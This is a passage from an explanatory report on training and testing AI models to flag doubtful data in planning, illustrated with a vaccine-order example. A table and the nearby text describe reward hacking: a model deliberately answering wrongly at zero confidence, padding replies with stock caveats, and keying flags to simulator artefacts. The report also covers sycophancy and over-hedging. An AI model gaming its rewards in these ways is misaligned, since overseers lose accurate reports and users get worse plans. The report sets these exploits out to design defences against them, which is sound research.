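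If the user is the official who produced the data, the assistant should describe the fault as a property of the method or as a mismatch to explain: "The clinics reported giving 29,700 doses, but the stock book shows 25,000 received. Do you know what accounts for the difference?" The official may know of a delivery that nobody entered, and is often the best person to check.

People may react worst to doubt about a figure they already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected stated uncertainty to reduce trust more when the evidence better fits people's existing beliefs. But in their experiment on migration figures, van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they responded to uncertainty. The risk is therefore real but hard to predict,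 so the assistant should still give the warning, but word it tactfully.

When a user disputes a flag, the assistant's response should depend on whether the user has offered new evidence. If the officer replies, "We counted in March and found 10,400," the need falls to about 31,200 doses, and the assistant should drop the flag and shrink the reserve. If the officer replies, "That is the official total," the reply is true but isn't evidence about the projection's accuracy. The assistant should then briefly restate its evidence once and write the order the officer wants, noting the disagreement in one line of the list of assumptions. It can also suggest they agree in advance that the officer will ask for the reserve if a count in ten villages finds over 10 percent more infants than the ministry's list.

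The same fault often comes up again in a long conversation. After explaining it fully once, the assistant can use a short label such as "on the ministry's total". It should repeat the warning only when the fault changes another decision or the plan goes to a new reader. For example, it should remind a user who asks about outreach money, but not one who asks whether the vaccine fits in a 50,000-dose store.

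### When only the number is passed on

The officer's plan will probably go to a provincial office or an ordering program, and the warning may not go with it. In July 2026, the OECD described how official statistics can lose their reference period, revision footnotes or notes on method when people get them through chatbots. It therefore treats quality as a property of the whole chain from producer to user. It cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles thirty times each and never mentioned a retraction.

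*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss when one AI agent summarises a conversation for another. In 25-word summaries, facts such as times and decisions scored 0.97 to 1.00 for survival, where 1 means everything survived, but the remarks qualifying those facts scored only 0.53 to 0.69. These remarks included hedges such as "not confirmed", but the study is mainly about privacy, so the rate for hedges alone may differ.

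A vague warning has little effect even if it is kept. GPT-5-mini disclosed a private fact in 44 of 48 cases when given no warning, in 35 when told to "use discretion", and in 2 when told the fact was confidential. "The data may be inaccurate" would probably work about as well as "use discretion".

Instructions to preserve the remarks did not reliably prevent disclosure. A separate field listing who could see each fact worked much better, with no disclosures in 48 cases for either of the two main models. When 30 percent of the labels were wrong, one model made 11 disclosures and the other made 15, so the field helps only if its labels are right.

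For the vaccine order, the assistant can put the warning into the table itself. Here the second district has a recent count:

| District | First order on ministry infant total, reserve not included (doses) | Reserve (doses) | 80% range of need (doses) | Basis of infant total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 10,800 | 30,600–43,500 | Projected from 1984 census, probably too low |
| B | 24,000 | 500 | 23,300–24,700 | Counted in March 2026 |

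Someone who copies the order column will usually copy its heading too. The range field gives the likely need, so a program can hold any order below that range, like District A's, until a person confirms that the reserve is in place. The quality field, in the last column, lets the province pick out the districts that need a count.

The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* describes another label, a check mark next to each number that matches the official data. Like the IMF's database queries, the check mark guards only against misquoting, so a plan also needs the quality field.

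Repeated handovers add to the loss. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents passing on rules they had worked out, and found that most of the loss came from summarising summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that part of the loss. A national summary should likewise draw on the district plans instead of the provincial summaries.

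If a form has only one box, the officer and the province should agree on which number goes in it, because whoever reads the form will take that number for the whole need. On the assumed costs, 40,800 is the safer choice. The officer should also tell the ministry why the order is higher than its infant total implies, so that nobody assumes the order is a mistake and cuts it back to 30,000.

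## Training a model to respond to bad data without hedging everywhere

Ordinary training tends to produce a reply that orders 30,000 doses without mentioning that the infant total is a projection. A developer who penalises that reply carelessly may get one that hedges too much instead. To get a good reply, the developer needs to reward stated doubts that improve the plan and penalise the rest.

### Why training favours confident answers

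Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning. Many also use a reward model, a second model trained on people's or other models' comparisons of answers to give preferred answers higher scores. They then train the assistant to give answers that score well.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models score hedging. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models tended to score wrong answers higher without the hedge, when they should have done the opposite. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

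*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already found that reward models favour confident answers regardless of quality. Neither result shows that human raters have the same bias, although their comparisons of answers are a likely source of it. Some benchmarks also favour giving an answer over admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the scoring guide of WildBench, which grades replies to real users, suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor fabrications.

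*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning. It measured calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between the model's confidence and the share of answers that were right. If a model is 90 percent confident in a group of answers and 60 percent of them are right, that group's gap is 30 percentage points. On multiple-choice exam questions, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format raised calibration error by another 2.7 points.

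The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from a user. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. An assistant that reviews its own vaccine plan may therefore rate it too highly.

Developers can repair some of this in the reward model. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from blunt ones, and removed it. This reduced the bias in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 percent. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two other repairs, one to the reward model and one to the scores it gives during training. Both reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy. But removing a reward model's penalty for hedging doesn't enable it to detect whether a doubt about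 the infant total would change the order.

### Agreeing with the user

An officer who believes that coverage is 99 percent will probably rate a reply that accepts the figure more highly than one that questions it. Fein and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly. The models sided with the user between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Removing an internal direction didn't help with this problem, because it also made the models agree less with users who were right.

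There is only weak evidence that training a model to agree with users damages its calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for accepting planted wrong answers. Agreement earned 1 point, contradiction lost 1, hedging earned 0.2, and confident wording earned a bonus of up to 0.5. After 750 training steps, calibration error on 1,000 exam questions had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance.

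The model's calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. Sahoo suggests that the model's earlier training limited the reward's effect, and that training with the reward for longer might have a larger effect. The exam questions also contained no user opinions, so a model could stay well calibrated on them and still accept a figure of 99 percent because an officer insists on it. A developer should test for that separately.

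### Rewards that pay for calibration

The usual reward for a question with a known answer is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, and subtracted a squared confidence error:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 20 percent confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.04.

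A model with a 70 percent chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70 percent confidence and 0.40 if it states 100 percent. If its chance of being right is p, it earns the most by stating p, and its average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only to be correct. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1 percent and 63.0 percent respectively.

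On six other benchmarks, calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still too big for sizing a reserve stock. A ministry shouldn't assume that calibration on trivia carries over to vaccine orders.

If a developer doubles the weight on the confidence error, the best average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model that deliberately answers wrongly with confidence 0 gets a reward of 0, so it scores higher by doing this on every question it would probably get wrong.

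Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this can happen in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similar set of questions with paragraphs removed. Its accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
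| Damani and colleagues' reward | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| The same with the confidence penalty doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The damage was proportionally greatest on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Doubling the penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only calibration, not correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

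Tan and colleagues also discuss a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 80 percent sure. This rule suits a quiz better than a plan. A reward for planning should instead penalize a refusal by the loss that would result from whatever the officer would do without help, such as repeating last year's order.

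### The interval score

A reward for right and wrong answers doesn't work well for quantities, because a forecast of 37,800 doses will almost never be exactly right. For an interval with a stated probability of 1 − α, statisticians use the interval score, where lower is better:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × the distance by which the interval misses

The last term is zero if the interval contains the true value. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which it misses the true value adds 10 to the score. An interval 20 wide that misses by 5 scores 20 + 50 = 70, while one 40 wide that contains the true value scores 40.

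The score, where lower is better, rewards a model for giving the interval it believes. Raising the top of an 80% interval by one dose adds 1 to the score, but also subtracts 10 if the true value lies above the top. Raising it therefore helps only while the true value has more than a 1 in 10 chance of being above the top. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best interval leaves out 10 percent at each end.

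Suppose a forecast's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 doses. The correct 80% interval is about 2,560 doses wide and scores 3,510 on average. An interval half as wide scores worse, at 4,440, and so does one twice as wide, at 5,160.

The score is measured in doses, so a national order would count for far more in training than a clinic's order. Dividing each score by the total in the table solves this.

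### What carries over from simulated data

Real tables whose true values are known are scarce, so a developer would have to simulate most of the training data. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that training on easily generated simulated data can transfer to other tasks. The paper uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to mean that a model produces random outputs with the right frequencies, such as heads half the time when asked for a coin flip.

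Researchers trained 12 models to produce random numbers from 24 families of distributions, then tested them on 12 other families. The error typically fell to between a half and a quarter of its earlier level. Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. When they asked Qwen3-14B 100 times for a random city, food or similar item, the share of distinct answers rose from 11 to 49 percent. Results were mixed when the models had to write exam questions with the right answer spread evenly over A, B, C and D.

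The training also substantially lowered scores on school arithmetic problems, though by different amounts in different models. That would be a serious side effect for a model that has to add up clinic returns, so a developer should test arithmetic again after any such training.

These results make it more plausible that a model trained on simulated tables could learn something useful for real ones. They don't show that a model can learn to recognise its own errors, let alone errors in a ministry's data.

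### A proposal: training on paired requests

What follows is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested. A developer would train the model on paired requests, which are two versions of one request, one with sound data and one with a known fault added. The developer could produce them in five steps:

1. Simulate a true population, such as the infants in each village of a district.
2. Generate the reports that clinics and officials would send, including ordinary random errors.
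3. Copy the file and add one fault of known size to the copy, such as an infant total from an old projection. Leave the evidence that a careful planner would look for, such as a note on the total's source.
4. Give the model the same request with each file, in separate conversations.
5. Work out what each plan would cost under the simulated truth, and give a higher reward for a lower cost.

The reward depends on the plan's result because a judge that graded the wording might have the same bias towards confident answers as the reward models. Rewarding the result also means that a model loses no reward for ignoring a fault too small to change the order.

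Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that developers should score a model's answers to related inputs together. Some changes to an input should leave the answer the same, while others should change it in a predictable way. For the officer's table, a different country name should not change the order, but an outdated infant total should. Pres and colleagues add that training needs a reward tied to the truth, because a model can be consistent by giving the same useless answer every time. This proposal uses the cost of the plan to tie the reward to the truth.

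### One pair from the data to the reward

Suppose the simulator creates a district with 12,600 infants, who need 37,800 doses. The sound file contains health workers' count of 12,500 infants from this year and a note that such counts are accurate to within 2 percent. The faulty file contains a total of 10,000 infants, projected from an old census. Both files include recent counts from other districts, which are spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent above those districts' projections.

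A spare dose costs $1 and a missing dose costs $4, so the planning figure is again the 80th percentile. For the sound file, that is 37,950 doses. For the faulty file, the need could be from 30,000 to 42,000 doses, and the 80th percentile is 39,600. The table compares three ways of responding, and its last column shows the average over many simulated districts with the same two files but different true numbers.

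| Response | Order from the sound file | Order from the faulty file | Cost of both orders in this district | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust both totals | 37,500 | 30,000 | $32,400 | $24,900 |
| Add 32 percent to both totals | 49,500 | 39,600 | $13,500 | $16,800 |
| Adjust only the projected total | 37,950 | 39,600 | $1,950 | $5,400 |

If a model relies on both totals but adds a paragraph of caveats, the cost is still $32,400 because the caveats don't change its orders. Treating every total as unreliable costs $11,700 in spare doses for the reliable file alone.

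The developer needs many such districts because luck affects the result in each one. If the projection had been only 2 percent too low, ordering the 30,000 doses projected from the faulty file would have cost $2,400, while ordering 39,600 would have cost $9,000. A model trained on a few such cases would learn to trust projections.

The interval score works on the same pair. The right 80% intervals are 36,900 to 38,100 doses for the sound file and 31,200 to 40,800 for the faulty one. Both contain the true need, so their scores are just their widths, 1,200 and 9,600. If the model instead gave 29,400 to 30,600 for the faulty file, that interval would miss the true need by 7,200 doses and score 73,200.

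So far, the reward gives the model no credit for telling the officer about the fault. The developer can fix this by adding a simple program that simulates the officer. Whenever the model flags the infant total as doubtful, the program pays $1,000 for a count of infants and then orders the exact need. For the faulty file, the count saves an average of $4,800 in ordering errors, so the flag gains $3,800 after the cost of the count. For the sound file, the count saves only $600, so the flag loses $400. The reward then favors flagging the projection but not the recent count.

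To be realistic, the program should act on only some of the flags and receive imperfect counts. Otherwise the model will learn to rely on flags more than it should.

### How a model could exploit the rewards

Each of these rewards has a loophole that training could find. The table gives the most likely ones, with a remedy for each.

| Reward | Exploit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A point for mentioning the planted fault | A stock list of caveats that includes every common fault | Count only flags that name the column and the direction of the error, and charge reading time for each caveat |
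| A high hit rate for intervals | Very wide intervals | Use the interval score, which charges for width |
| A hit rate of exactly 80 percent | A huge interval four times in five and a tiny one the fifth time | Use the interval score for each interval |
| Correctness minus a heavy confidence penalty | "Unknown" with confidence 0 | Use Damani and colleagues' weights, and charge for leaving the officer without a plan |
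| Low plan costs, when most faulty files have the names of poor countries | Flags triggered by the country's name | Assign names at random, repeat each file under several names, and penalise any difference in the flags |
| Low plan costs, when one program plants every fault | Flags triggered by the look of planted faults | Run both files through the program, add harmless oddities to sound files, and use several programs |

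The last exploit is the hardest to prevent. For example, the program that plants the faults might round its figures differently from the rest of the table. The model could then spot faulty files by the rounding, without understanding the fault, and would miss the same fault in a real table. Testing the model on kinds of fault it never saw in training would reveal part of this problem, as would testing it on real cases where someone later found out the truth, such as the infant counts in Kinshasa.

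A model could also learn error patterns that are specific to the simulator. If every simulated projection is too low, the model will learn to raise old population totals, even for a country like Paraguay, where the projection was too high. The simulator should therefore produce errors in both directions, and the file should contain enough evidence to show which direction is more likely.

Penalizing length to reduce stock caveats can make a model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for each token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have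 missed the drop.

The same training without the length penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The model had already gone through instruction tuning, so this result doesn't rule out ordinary training as a cause of overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a trained model's length, confidence and agreement with users together whenever a developer tries to correct one of them. Of the 30 published corrections they surveyed, none reported enough to rule out a side effect of this kind.

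Taking away some of the simulated officer's reading time for each needless caveat is safer than penalizing every token, because the benefit of a useful flag can outweigh its penalty. A developer should still check that the model hasn't become more confident.

### Training, written guidelines or prompts

A ministry can change a prompt today, while retraining a model takes a developer or a skilled technical team. Prompting helps, but in direct comparisons it has helped much less than training. When Damani and colleagues told their conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty, calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with their new reward cut the error to 0.09 without that reasoning and to 0.03 with it.

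Prompts seem to have more effect when they ask for something specific. In the earlier test, a small model stated more of the relevant caveats when it planned for hazards first. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. This lowered calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how they asked. An officer could do something similar by pasting a finished plan into a new conversation and asking what might be wrong with it, although nobody seems to have tested this on plans.

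A developer can also correct a model's probabilities after training. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model, which is usually less accurate but better calibrated, to adjust its instruction-tuned version. The method looks for contradictions between the two. If the tuned model's forecasts for a group of events average 40 percent and a well-calibrated base model's average 50 percent, the tuned model's forecasts must be too low on average. The method needs no correct answers, and it cut calibration error by more than 40 percent on common multiple-choice tests. But it only adjusts probabilities, so it wouldn't teach a model to flag an old census.

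Written guidelines such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have the weakest evidence behind them. Guo and Wolfe's tests measure how closely OpenAI's models follow its document, but there appears to be no published comparison of models trained with and without a rule about flagging doubtful data. Guidelines are still useful because people outside the company can read them and object. They should also state the choices a reward depends on, such as how much worse a missing dose is than a spare one. If a developer's training code treats a missing dose as four times worse and the developer never publishes that ratio, the officer has no way to disagree with it.

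For now, a ministry's best option is probably to run the checks in code and prompt the model about specific hazards. A developer could try training a small open model on the paired requests first. Baldelli and colleagues used fewer than 2,000 different prompts and four graphics processors for each model, so a first trial needn't be expensive. It should compare the trained model with the original model given a good prompt, since training is only worthwhile if it works better than prompting.

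## Testing whether warnings track the data

To compare a trained model with a well-prompted one, a developer has to measure how well each model's warnings match the faults in the data. Counting caveats, the easiest method, would pick the wrong model. In the earlier district officer example, the over-hedged reply had four caveats and led to too small an order, while the good reply had one flag and led to a safe order. Longer replies also tend to contain more caveats.

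### Scoring pairs of requests

The paired requests proposed for training can also serve as a test if each planted fault is large enough to change the plan. The score is the share of faulty files that the model flags minus the share of sound files that it flags. (Medical researchers use the same measure for diagnostic tests and call it Youden's index.)

The table shows three imaginary models. The last two columns assume 1,000 real requests, of which 200 have bad data.

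| Model | Faults caught | False alarms | Score | Useful flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags every table | 100% | 100% | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Flags selectively | 60% | 10% | 0.5 | 120 | 80 |

A flag from the model that flags everything leaves the chance that the data are bad at 20 percent, so the officer learns nothing from it. A flag from the selective model raises that chance to 60 percent (120 of 200), and the absence of a flag lowers it to 10 percent (80 of 800).

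If faults are rare, most flags will be false even from a good model. If 20 tables in 1,000 were bad instead of 200, the selective model would raise 12 correct flags and 98 false ones, but its score would still be 0.5. The tester should therefore report both rates with the score, so that a ministry can work out what to expect from its own tables.

The score also leaves out costs. In the cold store example, an early warning saved $40,000 and a check cost $500. If officers checked every flag, the model that flags everything would save $7.5 million over the 1,000 requests with 200 bad tables, and the selective model would save $4.7 million. The selective model does better only if officers who see a flag on every table check fewer than about 63 percent of them. But a ministry that wants every table checked can order that without the flags, so a score of 0 still fairly describes the value of the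 first model's flags.

The test would be harder with a third version of each file that contains a real fault too small to change the plan, such as a few rounded figures. The tester should count a prominent warning about this fault as a false alarm, because the model has found a real fault but misjudged whether it matters. A single line stating an assumption shouldn't count as a false alarm, because it takes the officer almost no time to read.

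With 100 pairs, the selective model's score would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.11. That is small enough to distinguish the model from one that flags at random, but not from one that scores 0.45. With 400 pairs, the margin would fall to about 0.06.

### Whether the flag names the real fault

A model can flag the right file for the wrong reason. If the infant total is out of date but the model's warning is about rounded clinic figures, the officer will check the clinics and still order too little. As in training, a flag should count only if it identifies the right column and the direction of the error. If a quarter of the selective model's hits were for the wrong fault, its share of faults caught would fall from 60 to 45 percent and its score from 0.5 to 0.35.

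A warning like "These figures may contain inaccuracies" doesn't count as a flag on either file because it names no specific fault, so a model that adds it to every reply scores 0. A model that lists every common fault in every reply also scores 0, because it always names the right fault but raises a false alarm on every sound file.

The tester should send the request as an officer would write it, without adding a field for data problems, and extract the column and direction from the reply afterwards. Such a field would make the flags easier to grade, but it would also prompt the model to look for problems. In Chen and Arifuzzaman's tests, a small model stated many more caveats when its routine made it consider hazards first. If a ministry's ordering system already has such a field, the test should include it, because the officers' requests will include it too.

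### Intervals and the cost of the plan

The tester can record how wide the model's 80% intervals are and how often they contain the true value. A model can have an overall hit rate of 80 percent even if its intervals are just as wide for good data as for bad. In the pair used to explain the training rewards, the right interval was 1,200 doses wide for the recent count of infants and 9,600 for the old projection. If a model gave an interval 7,200 doses wide around the middle of the plausible range in both cases, it would contain the true need every time for the count and 60 percent of the time for the projection, which averages 80 percent. The tester should report the hit rate separately for sound and faulty files, or use the interval score, which would average 9,600 for this model and about 6,080 for the right intervals (lower is better).

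Plan loss is the cost of the model's plan minus the cost of the best plan that could be made from the evidence in the file, averaged over many simulated districts. This baseline doesn't assume perfect foresight, because even an ideal planner can't know the exact need. The table gives the average cost per file for the responses compared in the training example.

| Response | Half of the files faulty | One in five faulty |
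|---|---|---|
| Trust every total | $12,470 | $5,550 |
| Add 32 percent to every total | $8,400 | $10,560 |
| Adjust only the projected totals | $2,700 | $1,440 |

Half of the files in a paired test are faulty, which makes blanket distrust look better than it is. In the first column, adding 32 percent to everything costs less than trusting everything, but in the second it costs almost twice as much. The two policies cost the same when about 37 percent of the files are faulty. The tester should therefore calculate the average cost separately for sound and faulty files, then weight the two averages by the share of faulty files a ministry sees in practice. If nobody knows that share, the tester can show results for several.

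Plan loss is the closest of these measures to what the officer cares about, but it can't replace the flag score. A model that uses its own estimate instead of the ministry's infant total, without saying so, could have a plan loss of zero, and the officer wouldn't know that the order departs from the official figure.

### Changing only the country's name

A name-swap test measures whether a country's name affects how often the model flags its data. The tester sends the same file several hundred times under each country name and compares the flag rates. Suppose the model flags a sound file in 10 percent of 400 runs when it is labeled Denmark and in 18 percent of 400 when it is labeled DR Congo. The 8-point gap is probably real, since its margin of error is about 5 points, but an overall false alarm rate of 14 percent would have hidden it. The tester should also run the test with faulty files,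 because a model biased in favor of rich countries will miss faults in files labeled with their names.

A model can also flag the same file differently from run to run, even when the name stays the same. If the flags differ in 6 percent of repeated runs with the same name and 7 percent of runs with swapped names, the name has little or no effect.

The file has to be equally plausible under every country's name. A model may know that DR Congo held its last census in 1984, which is a legitimate reason to doubt an unsourced total of infants there. A Danish total projected from a 1984 census would also be odd, since Denmark keeps a population register. Faults that could occur in any country's data, such as rows that don't add up, avoid both problems.

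Testers could vary the language of the request in the same way. Officials in many countries will write in languages other than English, and there is some evidence, described below, that this can affect a model's accuracy.

### Ratings by working planners

A simulation can't show whether a flag would help a real officer. The suggested check might take longer than the deadline allows, or the officer might have known about the fault for years. People who draw up such plans for a living can judge this, so they should rate a sample of the replies for usefulness without knowing which model wrote them.

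Ratings alone could reward agreement with the planner, as they can in training. It would be better to give each planner one reply, chosen at random, and ask what they would order before asking how useful the reply was. A flag has worked if planners ask for a count of infants and failed if they order 30,000 doses anyway, whatever rating they give it. If it works but planners dislike it, the wording may need to be more tactful. At least two planners should see each reply, because one person's rating may mostly reflect personal taste.

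### How scoring encourages guessing

Most existing tests do little to reward models for expressing doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models invent facts partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 8 right and scores 68. A developer who chooses between them by score will choose the one that guesses.

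Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer, as described earlier. At a target of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. In the exam above, the guesser would gain 68 points for its right answers and lose 96 for its 32 wrong ones, ending with −28, while the other model would still score 60.

The same arithmetic shows how a test's scoring affects when a model should flag a fault. If a useful flag earned 1 point and a false alarm lost 3, a model would do best by flagging only faults it was at least 75 percent sure about. That is much too strict for the cold store, where a flag was worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 80. To encourage flags at that level, a false alarm should lose only 1/79 of a point. Whoever sets these points decides how cautious the model should be, and should publish the choice.

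Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, because the main ones dominate the leaderboards. Their argument also applies to a paired test for planning, since developers have little reason to train for one small test among dozens that reward a confident number. Changing the popular data-analysis benchmarks to give points for naming a fault and deduct points for false alarms would probably have more influence.

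### What reasoning models do when there is no good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. Some questions had unknown answers or left out necessary details. Others rested on false premises or outdated information, like a plan based on an old census. A model did well if it declined to give a definite answer to these questions. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones.

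Reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, and worsened it even in maths and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. The result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, though the paper's abstract describes it as surprising, because such training usually rewards a correct final answer and the training problems nearly always have one.

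A later study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a question can be solved but fail to say so when it can't. If they also have some grasp of whether data is reliable, training them to report their doubts may be easier than training them to recognise suspect data.

The models in both studies are now more than a year old. In TrustDABench, published in August 2026, the best of eight newer models still scored only 24 percent on tables that no longer contained the answer. *Overview*, a summary of the system card (the developer's testing report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model pushed back against false premises 80 percent of the time, the highest rate among the models compared. These two results don't show a trend, because a false premise in a question is a different problem from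 conflicting rows in a table, and the tests gave credit for different things.

None of this shows how reasoning affects planning. Thinking for longer might well help a model check totals or weigh the consequences of a shortage.

### What developers measure

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models follow its Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific provisions. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87 percent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the older GPT-4o in 72 percent. The 2-point gap between the first two is small enough to be chance.

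The set has 596 conversations for 225 provisions, an average of fewer than three each. Even if one provision covers stating uncertainty when it would change what the user does, two or three conversations can't show how reliably a model does so. Guo and Wolfe describe the set as a "low-resolution view" and say it is limited to simple everyday requests. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each provision is or how often it comes up.

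System cards include tests of particular kinds of dishonesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, has one called "blocker deception", presumably about models that hide an obstacle they met. The October card before it, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also lists a test with a broken search tool and one based on conversations in which users had flagged a problem. A broken search tool is easy to notice, but an infant total from an old projection loads normally, so the model has to discover the fault before it can be honest about it.

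Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, their shared card describes an exercise with teams of biologists in which the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty and the relative importance of technical details". An assistant with the same weakness might find both the rounded clinic figures and the old census, then give them equal space in its reply. But biology research is very different from ordering vaccines, so this finding is a reason to run the test rather than a prediction of its result.

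Anthropic comes closest to measuring both sides of the problem in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, invented facts and excessive agreement with users fell markedly, while "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, rose slightly. This suggests that developers should measure the two sides together, although a discouraging tone isn't the same as a false alarm, and cheerful replies can contain false alarms too.

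These tests don't cover most of the planning problem. Their descriptions don't suggest that they give a model the same table with and without a fault, so a model could score high for honesty by qualifying everything. They also don't appear to measure whether a warning changes the plan, or how much harm the plan would do if the data are wrong. A ministry choosing between two assistants would have to test these things itself.

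### Errors by model graders

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so testers usually have another model grade them. In the Model Spec test, GPT-5 Thinking uses a short rubric for each conversation and scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7. A reply counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7. To check the rubrics, researchers labelled sample replies themselves and investigated any disagreement with the grader.

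Different graders can give different results. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used three models to judge how well 16 models, including the judges themselves, followed the rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh, and both slightly preferred their own replies when judging by their own developer's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was harsher on Anthropic's models. The wording of a rule also affected the judgments, and judges sometimes marked a reply as a violation even though it followed the spirit of the rule. These judges are old, but a tester should still use a grader from a different developer than the model under test, and preferably more than one.

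Random grading errors do limited damage to a paired test. Suppose the grader misses 10 percent of real flags and wrongly finds a flag in 5 percent of the replies that have none. The selective model's 60 percent is then measured as 56 percent and its 10 percent as 13.5 percent, so its score falls from 0.5 to 0.425. Every score is multiplied by the same factor, which is 1 minus the two error rates, or 0.85 here. A model that flags everything still scores 0. The tester can estimate the factor by having people grade a few hundred of the same replies, then divide the scores by it.

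Grading errors that differ between sound and faulty files are more serious. A grader told that the infant total is wrong may read "population data can be unreliable" as a warning about that total, but ignore the same sentence in the reply about the sound file. If it did this in 30 percent of the faulty cases, a model that attached that sentence to every reply would score 0.3 instead of 0. So the grader should not be told which file the model received. It can list the columns a reply questions and the direction of each suspected error, and a few lines of code can compare that list with the planted fault.

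Graders may also score answers lower just for hedging, as the reward models did in Fein and colleagues' tests. This matters most when graders rate overall quality, and much less when they only have to extract a flag's content.

### Models that recognise a test

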